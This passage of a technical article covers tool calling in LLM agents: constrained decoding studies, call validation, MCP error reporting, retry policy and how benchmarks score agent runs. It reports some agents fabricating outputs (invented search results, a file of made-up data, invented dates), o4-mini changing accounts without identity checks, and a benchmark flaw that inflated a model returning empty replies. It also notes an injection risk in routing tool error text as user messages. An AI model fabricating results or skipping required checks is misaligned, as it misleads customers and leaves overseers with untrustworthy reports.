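Li and colleagues tested XGrammar-2 with four Llama models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's calls with the expected ones. Every call was valid with the constraint on. The last column below shows valid calls minus correct ones, assuming that every case produced a call under the constraint.

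| Model | Valid without constraint | Correct: without → with | Valid but wrong: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.07% | 6.07% → 32.84% | 16.00% → 67.16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.70% | 33.12% → 77.75% | 7.58% → 22.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.95% | 59.48% → 80.93% | 7.47% → 19.07% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.94% | 45.60% → 86.41% | 6.34% → 13.59% |

These are large gains, and they aren't confined to small models. Nearly half of the 70B model's unconstrained calls were malformed, and the constrained 3B model beat it easily. (The B stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.)

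But the share of calls that were valid but wrong more than doubled for every model. Without the constraint, a validator would have stopped many of these cases as malformed calls. Now they reach the tool, and the developer gets no error to show that the model is struggling. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of constrained decoding, because the benchmark counts a malformed call as a failure, whereas many harnesses would return the error and let the model try again.

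Verma found much smaller gains on a later version of BFCL. The constraint raised Qwen3-8B's valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and the constraint did not change their accuracy of 55.5% and 54.5%.

Llama-3.1-8B produced 67% valid calls in one study and 100% in the other. The studies used different versions of the benchmark, and Verma used one of its simple categories. Differences in prompting may also have mattered. A developer can roughly estimate how much strict mode will help by counting malformed calls in the agent's own logs. If there are hardly any, strict mode won't add much accuracy.

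Forcing a format can also make answers worse. Verma gave three models 200 school maths problems and compared their answers with no required format, with a request for JSON, and with a JSON grammar enforced. The request alone did little harm and helped two of the models. Adding the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.5% to 55.2%. An earlier study that Lee cites found that enforcing a format lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, so a small average drop can hide one model that does very badly. But the maths result doesn't necessarily apply to tools, since the same Llama model lost no accuracy on function calls.

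### Constraints can discourage abstention

Sometimes the right decision is to call no tool, which researchers call abstention. Lee tested whether a constraint makes models worse at this even when the grammar still allows it. He took 200 user requests from a benchmark called MetaTool and gave each to the model twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without. In the second case the correct answer was "None". He ran three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 in English and Korean, under three conditions:

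- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **First line:** the model could write anything, but generation stopped at the end of the first line.
- **Constrained:** the model had one line and could write only one of the ten tool names or "None".

The middle condition separates the effect of the grammar from the effect of a shorter answer. The prompt was identical in all three.

| Model and language | Correct tool: free | First line | Constrained | Correct abstention: free | First line | Constrained |
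|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0% | 16.5% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8% | 34.0% | 45.0% | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9% | 30.5% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 4B, English | 12.9% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0% | 55.2% | 68.7% | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% |

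Overall, the constraint made the models more likely to call a tool. They correctly abstained less often than when writing freely in four of the six rows, by 8.8 to 29.5 points, and the other two rows barely changed. Tool selection improved in all six, although most of the 4B model's improvement came from stopping after one line.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the requests an agent receives. For the 1.7B model in English, the constraint raised accuracy by 11.2 points on requests that needed a tool and lowered it by 26.5 points on requests that didn't. Total accuracy therefore falls once more than about 30% of requests need no tool, since 11.2 / (11.2 + 26.5) ≈ 0.30. If an unwanted refund does more harm than a missed one, the constraint stops being worthwhile at a lower percentage.

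For the smallest model in Korean, cutting the answer to one line lowered abstention by 20 points, and adding the grammar then raised it by 19.5. The middle condition was worth including because a comparison of only the first and last conditions would have found almost no effect.

Lee argues that the grammar repairs unreadable output and doesn't improve the model's judgement. Across the experiment, the grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions compared with the first-line condition. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, but the other 153 had contained a readable wrong answer, so the grammar did improve some decisions. In an additional analysis of 16 models, Lee couldn't separate his explanation from the simpler one that models with more errors have more to gain.

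He also recorded how much probability the mask removed at the first token, which is 1 − Z in the formula above. In an exploratory analysis, the removed probability had little relation to the harm done to an answer when it was below about 0.48, but the harm rose steeply above that level. He had predicted that the removed probability would explain the differences between English and Korean, but it didn't.

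### A response schema can block tool calls entirely

Some developers need an agent's final reply in JSON as well, so that other software can read it. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that one of their company's agents stopped using its tools when they added a schema for the reply. They then tested six open-weight models, from 20 billion to 397 billion parameters, on tasks that needed outside information. All six called their tools in 100% of sessions when given tools alone, and in 0% when a response schema was added. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini called tools in both conditions.

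Telling the models to use a tool didn't help, and neither did the setting that is supposed to force a tool call. A reply schema with only one to three fields had the same effect as a large one. Fine-tuned versions of a model also failed, including one trained on 6,000 examples.

The researchers traced the cause for Qwen models in one serving program. A Qwen model opens a tool call with a special tag, but a reply under the schema has to start with a JSON brace, so the mask blocks the tag however high the model scores it. Training didn't help because it changes the model's scores, which the mask overrides. The researchers didn't trace the other model families in the same way.

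The replies still passed validation. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists, and Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" without searching. At the shop, an agent with this fault could return a well-formed summary of a 40-dollar refund it never issued, and only the ledger would show that the refund was missing.

Li, Zhang and Lv fixed the problem by splitting the work into two passes. The model first uses its tools with no response schema, then writes the JSON reply with the tools switched off. Tool use returned to 100% and every reply was valid, but the method needed an extra model call and more tokens. Anthropic says developers can use strict tools and JSON replies in the same request, so the conflict isn't inherent to constrained decoding. An engine can avoid it with a grammar that allows either a tool call or the final reply.

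### Do the small-model results apply to larger ones?

Masking prevents a model of any size from giving an answer that the grammar excludes, which is why the 397B model failed in the same way as the 20B one.

Lee's abstention losses are much less certain to carry over. They were smaller in the 4B model than in the other two, but three sizes from one model family aren't enough to establish a trend. Lee also tested the models with plain text completion instead of the chat format developers normally use to deploy them. In a side test without constraints, the chat format nearly eliminated unreadable answers, so a grammar would have far less to repair. For the smallest model in Korean, the share of unreadable answers fell from 65.2% to 1.5%.

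On the other hand, the chat format led models to open with words that no tool name begins with, so a mask applied from the first token would remove more of the probability they assigned. For the 4B model in English, the typical probability removed would rise from 0.27 to 0.99. The abstention loss in a deployed chat agent could therefore be smaller or larger than Lee measured.

None of these studies measures abstention with strict mode on and off in a leading commercial model. Developers can run that comparison on their own agent, using the same requests both times. The requests should include complaints with no order number and questions that need no tool. If the agent also has to reply in JSON, some runs should enforce both schemas.

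## Checking each call before it runs and reporting errors to the model

Even with strict decoding, a call can be cut off halfway or name an order that doesn't exist. The harness and the tool therefore check every call before anything runs. If a check fails, they also have to return an error message explaining what went wrong, and the model's next attempt depends heavily on that message.

### From text to refund in seven steps

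The pseudocode below handles a refund of a stated amount for a damaged item. Each `fail` stops the process and returns an error.

```
run_refund(text, customer):
  1  call  = parse(text)                        or fail "unreadable call"
  2  tool  = find_tool(call.name)               or fail "unknown tool"
  3  check_fields_and_types(call, tool.schema)  or fail, listing bad fields
  4  check_values(call, tool.schema)            or fail, listing bad values
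  5  order = find_order(call.order_id, customer)
     item  = find_item(order, call.item_id)     or fail "not found"
  6  call.amount <= item.price - item.refunded  or fail "refund too large"
  7  return tool.run(call)
```

Steps 1 to 4 need only the call and the tool definition, so the harness can run them. Steps 5 and 6 need the shop's records, so they belong in the refund tool. Step 5 searches only the signed-in customer's orders. Steps 6 and 7 should run in one database transaction, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both pass step 6 before either records its refund.

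Suppose the model swaps two digits of the order number and writes the amount as a word. All three calls below give the right reason and item number.

| Call | Order and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1402, "forty" | Step 3 fails: `amount` must be a number |
| Second | 1402, 40 | Step 5 fails: this customer has no order 1402 |
| Third | 1042, 40 | Runs and pays 40 dollars |

The first call contained two mistakes, but the validator stopped at step 3, so it reported the second only after the model made another attempt. Reporting every problem found within a step avoids some of these extra attempts. A call for 400 dollars with the right order number would get as far as step 6.

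Components that parse the same text separately can get different results, so the harness should parse each call once and pass on the parsed call.

A parse error can come from the inference engine, the program that runs an open-weight model, rather than from the model itself. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, ran the same tasks on several engines. One, llama.cpp, couldn't parse Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls, while vLLM and SGLang rejected conversation histories that contained several calls. On these three engines, the model's score for reaching the right final state was between 0.34 and 0.41, compared with at least 0.81 on the researchers' own engine. A developer who sees many parse errors should read the model's raw output before replacing the model.

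### Gecko, a published validator

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a model rehearse its tool calls on simulated tools before it uses the real ones. The system's validator parses the call, finds the tool, and checks for missing or undeclared fields. It then checks types, and after that bounds, patterns and permitted values. After these fixed rules, a second language model looks for arguments that fit the schema but contradict the tool's description. For example, if a share-price tool requires a ticker symbol, "Apple Inc." passes the rules because it is a string, but the second model should flag it because the tool needs "AAPL".

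On one part of the Berkeley benchmark, the validator accepted every correct call and caught every error that the rules could express. It caught 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning, depending on which model did the checking. That model is prompted to treat an argument as valid when it is unsure, which probably explains both the lack of false alarms and the missed errors.

Removing the whole validator lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on multi-step tasks only from 72.0% to 70.5%. Removing the component that judges whether the agent has finished the user's task lowered it to 61.5%. Checking individual calls therefore contributed much less to task success than checking the outcome. But success rates don't measure the harm a bad call can do, and preventing that harm is the main reason to validate a payment.

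A validator can also filter several attempts at the same request. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) split a long list of tools into small groups and ask the model for a call from each. They discard calls with unknown tools, wrong field names or wrong types, then let the model choose again from the tools that remain. With 20 candidate tools, this raised a 1.5B model's average score from 29.48% to 54.58%. Shortening the list with a text search alone raised it to 45.27%, so filtering wasn't responsible for the whole gain.

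### Rejecting or repairing a bad call

Some harnesses repair malformed calls instead of rejecting them. They might turn the string "12" into the number 12 or drop a field the schema doesn't declare. This saves a model call, and for "12" the intended value is fairly obvious. It is less obvious for "40,00", which means forty in much of Europe but becomes 4,000 if the repair code strips commas.

Dropping a field can be worse. A model might add `dry_run: true` because other tools use this field to preview an action. If the harness drops the field, the call makes a real payment instead of previewing one.

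A repair is reasonably safe when the input has only one plausible reading and the discarded part couldn't have changed what the tool does. The harness should validate the repaired call again from step 3, since a converted number may still be out of range.

During development, silent repair hides defects that the developer could fix. Suppose a badly worded description leads the model to write half of all amounts as strings. With automatic conversion, every test passes and the error count stays at zero. The defect appears only when another client uses the tool without the conversion, or when a new model starts writing "40 dollars". Developers should turn repairs off in tests, or at least count each repaired call as a failure. They can then use the counts to decide whether to include a particular repair in production.

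### Which errors reach the model

MCP servers can report a failed call in two ways. A protocol error replaces the result and goes to the client software, which may not pass it to the model. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result marked `isError: true`, and clients are supposed to show it to the model.

Before SEP-1303, a change proposal from August 2025, the specification was ambiguous about bad arguments because it listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors. The proposal, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), gives the example of a flight-booking tool that requires a future date. The tool's schema can enforce the date format but can't compare the date with today's. If the server returns only a protocol error, the model doesn't receive the reason the call failed. According to the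 proposal, the coding assistant Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same request three times.

SEP-1303 reclassified all argument validation failures as tool execution errors, so the model can now read them and correct its call. For example, an error message can include the current date and the rule that dates must be in the future. The July 2026 revision keeps this rule but still treats malformed requests and calls to unknown tools as protocol errors.

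For cases the specification leaves open, Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a guide to the Python library, suggests asking "could a smarter model have avoided this?" If so, the model should receive the error. By that test, the model should also receive errors about unknown tool names, although the specification treats them differently. The harness can send these errors at step 2 because it has the list of real names.

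The Python guide also warns developers never to return an error message as a normal result, because the model will mistake it for the tool's answer. If the code crashes unexpectedly, the Python library tells the model only that the call failed and writes the details to the server's log. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the equivalent guide for TypeScript, explains that the text of any exception goes to the model by default. TypeScript developers therefore have to catch database errors that might reveal how the server works.

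*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) collected 21 failures from ten public MCP servers, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending arguments of the wrong type. Three could be recognized as failures only by understanding their text. Another eight shared the error code −32602, although five involved unknown tools and three involved bad arguments. None of the 21 had a machine-readable field for the specific cause or for whether a retry was safe. The text named a cause in 19 cases, so software usually has to interpret prose to respond correctly. The sample is small and omits timeouts and rate limits, where retry advice matters most.

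### What a useful error message contains

In *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, Caldeira (2026) built a small demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. An agent uses a tool called `transfer_funds` to move 12,500 dollars between two accounts. Transfers above 10,000 dollars need an approval code, which the user's prompt includes. One version of the tool states this rule only in its description, while the other enforces it with an `if`/`then` condition in the schema.

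The agent first makes the same call to both versions, without the approval code. The prose-only version accepts the arguments, but its ledger rejects the transfer. The agent receives only the message "transfer rejected" and doesn't try again. The strict version returns an error stating that `compliance_approval_code` is a required property, so the agent copies the code from the prompt, tries again and completes the transfer. Neither version lets an illegal transfer through, because both ledgers enforce the rule.

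The demonstration shows how a repair works but doesn't measure how often one is needed. Caldeira withholds the approval code from the first call because a capable model would often include it. The harness also has instructions not to attempt a repair after a vague rejection, so the prose-only version couldn't have recovered. The two versions differ in their error messages as well as their schemas, so a prose-only tool whose code returned "approval code missing" might have done just as well.

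The approval code is only a placeholder. Caldeira notes that a real bank would check the approval on its server and wouldn't print the code in a schema. The agent may copy a code from an authorised source but must never make one up.

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tried to separate the effect of the schema from that of the error message. They gave an agent software-diagnosis tasks under three conditions: prose documentation, JSON Schema, and JSON Schema with detailed errors for each field. The rules were the same in all three. The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to finish each task.

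| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid but unproductive calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by about a third, but unproductive calls rose by even more. The total for the three kinds of bad call was nearly the same, at 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The pilot used eight tasks and one very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5B parameters. Because the model never completed a task, the study can't show whether detailed errors help a more capable agent recover.

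*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers had two models plan moves for 50 short text-adventure games. If a plan contained an impossible command, a validator rejected it and the model could try again, up to a total of four calls. The researchers varied only the information the model received about the failure.

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
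|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position and text of the bad command | 18 | 9 |
| Position, text and allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from listing the allowed commands. JSON and prose worked about equally well. Extra attempts helped little without new information. With the original error message, raising the limit from four calls to eight gave neither model any more wins on a subset of 15 games.

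For the refund tool, an error about `reason` should list the four accepted codes, and one about `item_id` should list the items in the order. A "not found" error can list the signed-in customer's own orders but nobody else's. An error about `amount` can state the highest refund allowed.

Listing alternatives also carries a risk that the games don't capture well. A model told to choose from four codes will probably choose one, and the validator will accept it even if it is wrong. The prompt for Gecko's second model instead forbids it to suggest correct values. That seems sensible for a language model, which might suggest something false, but ordinary code can read the accepted codes directly from the schema.

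### When to retry and when to stop

Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by what the agent should do next. Applied to the shop, their four kinds look like this:

| Kind of error | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixable | `reason` isn't an accepted code | Correct the call and try again |
| Temporary | The order database is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call, if that is safe |
| Permanent | The agent has no permission to issue refunds | Stop and tell the customer |
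| Ambiguous | The order doesn't exist | Depends on the conversation |

If `issue_refund` times out, the harness should check the ledger before repeating the call, since the first refund may have gone through. Alternatively, the payment service can give each refund a unique request number and ignore any number it has already processed.

Models often choose the wrong next step after a tool call fails. Woo and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on simulated temporary failures. When the error stayed in the tool's result, five of them correctly repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The same five acted correctly almost every time when the harness removed the failed call and described the failure in a note attached to the user's message.

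This arrangement caused a different fault in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after permanent errors. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note had no effect in any of 60 cases. The model stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the note came in a new user message after the failed call. The researchers then combined that new message with an untouched history. This combination worked well for most models, though it was not the best for every one. It raised success on one benchmark by 10 to 14 percentage points but had no measurable effect on another.

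The benefit was clearest when a coding agent lacked permission to fetch the data it needed. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new message, compared with about 60% of runs without it. In the rest, it wrote a file of invented results. However, the method copies a tool's error text into a message that the model treats as coming from the user, which is risky if outsiders can influence that text.

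The engine had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in the benchmark where it helped. A client given the error type in advance did 17 to 19 points better than the engine. Tool developers can supply this information by stating in each error whether a retry could work.

Some models also repeat calls that can't work. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to choose a call before and after seeing it fail. With four calls to choose from, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase occurred because the call's text was in the conversation and the models tended to copy it. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats even more common, because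 it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure stopped exact repeats under the most predictable decoding setting.

These models are far smaller than those in most commercial agents, so the effect may not be the same size in those agents. But a harness can block identical repeated calls with any model. Caldeira recommends storing a fingerprint of each failed call's arguments and refusing any later call that matches. The fingerprint should also include the tool's name, and the harness should still allow retries after temporary errors when the call is safe to repeat.

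A limit on retries stops the remaining loops, such as a model that tries a slightly different wrong date each time. On simple tasks, Gecko's accuracy rose from 92.25% with no retries to 96.50% with up to three, while average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first retry. These were rehearsals with simulated tools, but they suggest that two or three retries are enough. After that, the agent should tell the customer what it couldn't do or hand the case to staff.

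### What to log during development

For each failed call, the log should record:

- **Error class:** Sigdel and Baral's categories are a good starting point. They distinguish wrong tool names, malformed JSON, missing fields, wrong types, values outside a list, broken bounds or patterns, and failures at run time.
- **Tool and field:** If most errors involve one field, its description or schema probably needs work.
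- **Model version:** The fingerprint of the tool definition belongs here too, because either can change without the other.
- **Whether the retry succeeded:** The number of attempts and the exact error message show which messages are helping.

Developers should also keep the model's raw text next to the parsed call, so that they can tell a parser's mistake from the model's.

A retry can pass the schema with the wrong value, as when the model replaces "forty" with 400. If the log counts that retry as a success, it will make the error message look more effective than it is. In tests with known answers, the log should record separately whether the retry passed the validator and whether the ledger shows the right refund.

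## Measuring calls that fit the schema but are wrong

Suppose order 1042 contains a 180-dollar chair as well as the 40-dollar lamp, and the agent refunds the chair instead of the lamp. The call fits the schema, the customer owns the order, the amount matches the chair's price, and the refund is too small to need staff approval. Every check passes and no error is logged, but the customer has received 140 dollars too much.

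Developers find mistakes like this by running the agent on test cases whose correct outcome they know. The agent might pick the wrong tool, supply a wrong value, make an unnecessary call or omit a required one. It might also invent a result, such as promising the money by Friday when no tool returned a date.

There are four common ways to score such a test. A program can compare the agent's call with a stored reference call, or compare the shop's records after the run with the expected records. It can also check the trace, the full record of the run, against a set of rules. Alternatively, a second language model can read the trace and grade the run. The table shows how each method would score four runs in which the agent should have refunded the lamp.

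| What the agent does | Reference call | Final state | Trace rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the chair | Fails it | Fails it | Pass it, unless a rule ties the item to the complaint | May notice |
| Emails an apology but refunds nothing | Fails it | Fails it | Fail it if a rule requires a refund | May notice |
| Looks up the order twice, then refunds the lamp | Fails it | Passes it | Pass it, unless a rule limits lookups | Probably passes it |
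| Refunds the lamp and invents an arrival date | Passes it | Passes it, unless the test also covers the reply | Fail it if a rule compares the reply with tool results | May notice |

The extra lookup in the third row does no harm, so a developer may or may not want the test to fail it.

### Comparing the call with a reference

The best-known test of this kind is BFCL, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Each item has a user's request, one or more tool definitions and a stored answer. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a player asks for the chance of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 throws of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The stored answer is a call to `calc_binomial_probability` with `n=20`, `k=5` and `p=0.6`.

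The checker parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares these parts with the stored answer. Spacing therefore doesn't affect the result. Under the version 4 rules, as *UniACE* (2026) restates them, function and argument names must match exactly, including capital letters. Extra arguments count as errors, and the number of calls must be the same. The stored answer can list several acceptable values for one argument.

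The checker doesn't have to run the tool, so it can cover thousands of functions and always gives the same result for the same call. BFCL also tests abstention with requests that none of the listed tools can answer. Verma found that two models with nearly the same accuracy on calls differed widely on these requests. Llama-3.1-8B correctly made no call in 79% of cases and Mistral-7B in only 46%. A shop that tested only requests needing a refund would have missed this difference.

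According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, version 4 also tests web search and memory and measures how sensitive a model is to format. For multi-step tasks, it compares the state of simulated systems as well as the calls.

The checker can be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes correct calls that BFCL marks as failures. Some nested objects crash the comparison, and a list of lists can never match, because the checker reads the outer list as a set of alternative answers. Verma excluded one reasoning model because the parser couldn't read its call format. That model appeared to abstain correctly 97.5% of the time, which would have ranked it first of the four on that measure.

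In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) compared the official verdicts of four benchmarks with expert judgment. Three experts read the traces of 496 runs and decided whether each agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%), including 40 of the 200 from BFCL version 4. Some runs had been marked as failures because of punctuation or fields irrelevant to the task.

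Reference calls work best for single steps with one right answer. If a customer writes "my lamp from order 1042 arrived broken", the next call should be `look_up_order` with "1042", and a short program can check that. Reference calls work less well for a whole conversation, where the agent may sensibly ask a question first or look something up twice.

### Checking what changed

In June 2024 Sierra, a company that builds and deploys agents, released tau-bench, which scores the outcome of a run instead of the individual tool calls. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has tools, a written policy and a database. The retail version has 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks, according to *CAST* (2026). A run passes if the database ends in the one expected state and the agent's replies contain the required information. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the benchmark checks the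 replies by searching for exact strings.

Tau2-bench followed in June 2025 and tau3-bench in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers. Tau2-bench added technical-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that success fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. Tau3-bench added voice calls and searches through company documents, and corrected some existing tasks.

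To test the refund agent this way, the shop restores a copy of its database to a known state, gives the agent the complaint, and compares the ledger before and after. There should be one new 40-dollar refund for the lamp and no other changes. The agent may reach that result in any way.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the method because comparing databases involves no subjective judgement. But somebody still has to write the expected state, and may get it wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts on tau2-bench. In one case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

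The opposite error is more worrying before a release. Another customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed the test because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. A shop will have many tests like this, because refusing a refund also leaves the ledger unchanged. Each also needs a check on the reply to confirm that the agent refused for the right reason.

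While translating the benchmark into Japanese for *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) also found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no instructions about which to use, so the agent passed only if it guessed the expected one.

The other fault was in the original scoring code, which treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical breakdowns, retried them, and dropped the run from the average if they persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often returned nothing, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, ahead of all ten other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. A shop's test program should also count a run with no usable output as a failure.

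Mistakes by the simulated customer can also make a test run fail. Yano and colleagues used a model to sort failed runs by cause. Of the 63 failed runs for GLM-5.2 on the Japanese retail tasks, the sorting model attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. *Lost in Simulation* concludes more generally that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.

Thinkingbox, a newer benchmark, replaces the single expected database with a set of small checks for each task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, wrote 507 such tasks, covering retail refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and two kinds of office support. The checks require certain changes and forbid others. An agent that refunds a lamp but also edits the customer's address would fail.

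They also sorted the failed runs by their most visible symptom. On average across 14 models, 10.3% of failures were wrong updates, in which a tool ran successfully but left the records in the wrong state. Another 2.9% were missing actions. In 79.9%, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. They gave each run only one label, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that developers should include failing tools in their tests.

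### Checking rules over the trace

If the agent refunds the lamp without looking up the order and happens to guess the right item, the ledger will still be correct. Ordinary code can catch this by checking that `look_up_order` comes before `issue_refund`. It can also check that every date and amount in the reply appears in a tool result. Other rules, such as one against giving customers opinions, need a model to apply them.

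*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a system that automates both writing and checking rules. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool schemas and lists every explicit rule it finds. For an airline agent, it found 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions. AgentPex also predicts which calls the user's request should need. A model then scores the agent's trace from 0 to 100 against each group of rules. The researchers ran AgentPex on 424 tau2-bench traces produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

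AgentPex is a weak detector of failed tasks. Its score for the reply rules averaged 56.9 on runs that tau2-bench marked as failed and 70.2 on runs it marked as passed. If one failed run and one passed run were picked at random, the failed one would have the lower score about 68% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.680), compared with 50% for guessing. Flagging every run that scored below 65 caught 48% of the failures. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AgentPex can't replace hand-written expected outcomes, partly because a conversation doesn't always show what is in the database.

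AgentPex does better at finding broken rules. Human reviewers examined 13 violations it had reported and agreed with all of them. With a sample this small, a checker whose reports were wrong a fifth of the time would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time.

Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect tau2-bench score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Many of these violations look trivial. By far the most common in Claude's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But o4-mini changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity seven times, which neither of the other models did. Counting both violations equally isn't much use, so developers need to rank their rules by severity. AgentPex costs about two cents and takes a little over two minutes per trace.

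Rules of this kind wouldn't catch the refund for the chair. The agent looked up the order, chose an item in it and refunded the listed price, as the procedure requires.

### Asking a model to judge

A model judge is the easiest method to set up because it can work without a reference call, an expected database or a list of rules. It can also detect that a customer complained about a lamp but received money for a chair, though it may well miss that error on any given run.

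LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of MCP tools, relies on such a judge. Each time the model grades a run, it first writes a new list of key points for the task and then checks the run against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and the overall score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the agent acting differently between runs. The experts also disagreed with 29 of 95 verdicts, the highest rate of the four benchmarks, although the audit used a different agent for tau2-bench than for the other three.

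Judges do even worse when asked why a run failed. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, gave models the traces of failed runs, and the best model, GPT-5.1, identified the cause only 18.15% of the time. Their own system converts the trace into a graph of steps, then prompts a model with narrow questions, such as whether a tool call fits the purpose stated in the step before. With this system, accuracy on their dataset rose to between 28% and 54%. A developer could use such a system to decide which traces to read first, but its diagnoses are wrong too often to accept without reading the trace.

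Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend letting code decide everything it can. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, code checks the facts, and a model judges only matters such as the clarity of a message and can't overturn a failed factual check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in all 19 disagreements the benchmark had been too strict. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, so the comparison with other benchmarks isn't controlled. For the refund agent, code would read the ledger, and a model would judge whether the email explained the refund clearly.

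### Scoring the same runs in different ways

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared several of these methods on identical runs. The study used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Most of them always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out what the agent should have seen. Gurram wrote a validator with four components and used it to score 33,583 traces from 13 agents again:

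- **Tools:** The agent ran every required call, in the right order where order matters.
- **Parameters:** The arguments that actually ran match the user's request.
- **State:** For tasks that change something, the changes are exactly the required ones.
- **Answer:** The reply contains every required value, and each value in it comes from the correct tool results or the request, or follows from them by simple arithmetic.

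A run is correct only if it passes every component that applies. The refund for the chair would fail on parameters and state, and an invented arrival date would fail on the answer.

Gurram tested the simulation by replaying 10,396 logged tool results, and all of them matched. The validator agreed only moderately with three human annotators (kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the annotators had seen only short descriptions of the tasks. One adjudicator compared the 18 disagreements with the real tool results and found that the validator was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were ambiguous.

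The models' scores depended on the scoring method. A simple text match, which looks for words from the stored description in the answer, gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4%, while the validator gave it 5.6% on the same 306 runs. The model called no tool in 94% of those runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to pass the text match.

Gurram then measured the effect of one wrong argument in a paired test. Seven models each attempted the same tasks twice. In the second attempt, after the model wrote its first tool call, software replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fit the schema, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent could discover the error only from the result. This gave 1,085 pairs of runs. The table shows how often each method marked the runs wrong, first without the altered argument and then with it.

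| Scored by | All 1,085 pairs | 376 pairs in which the altered run's calls all passed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% → 74.5% | 26.3% → 71.0% |
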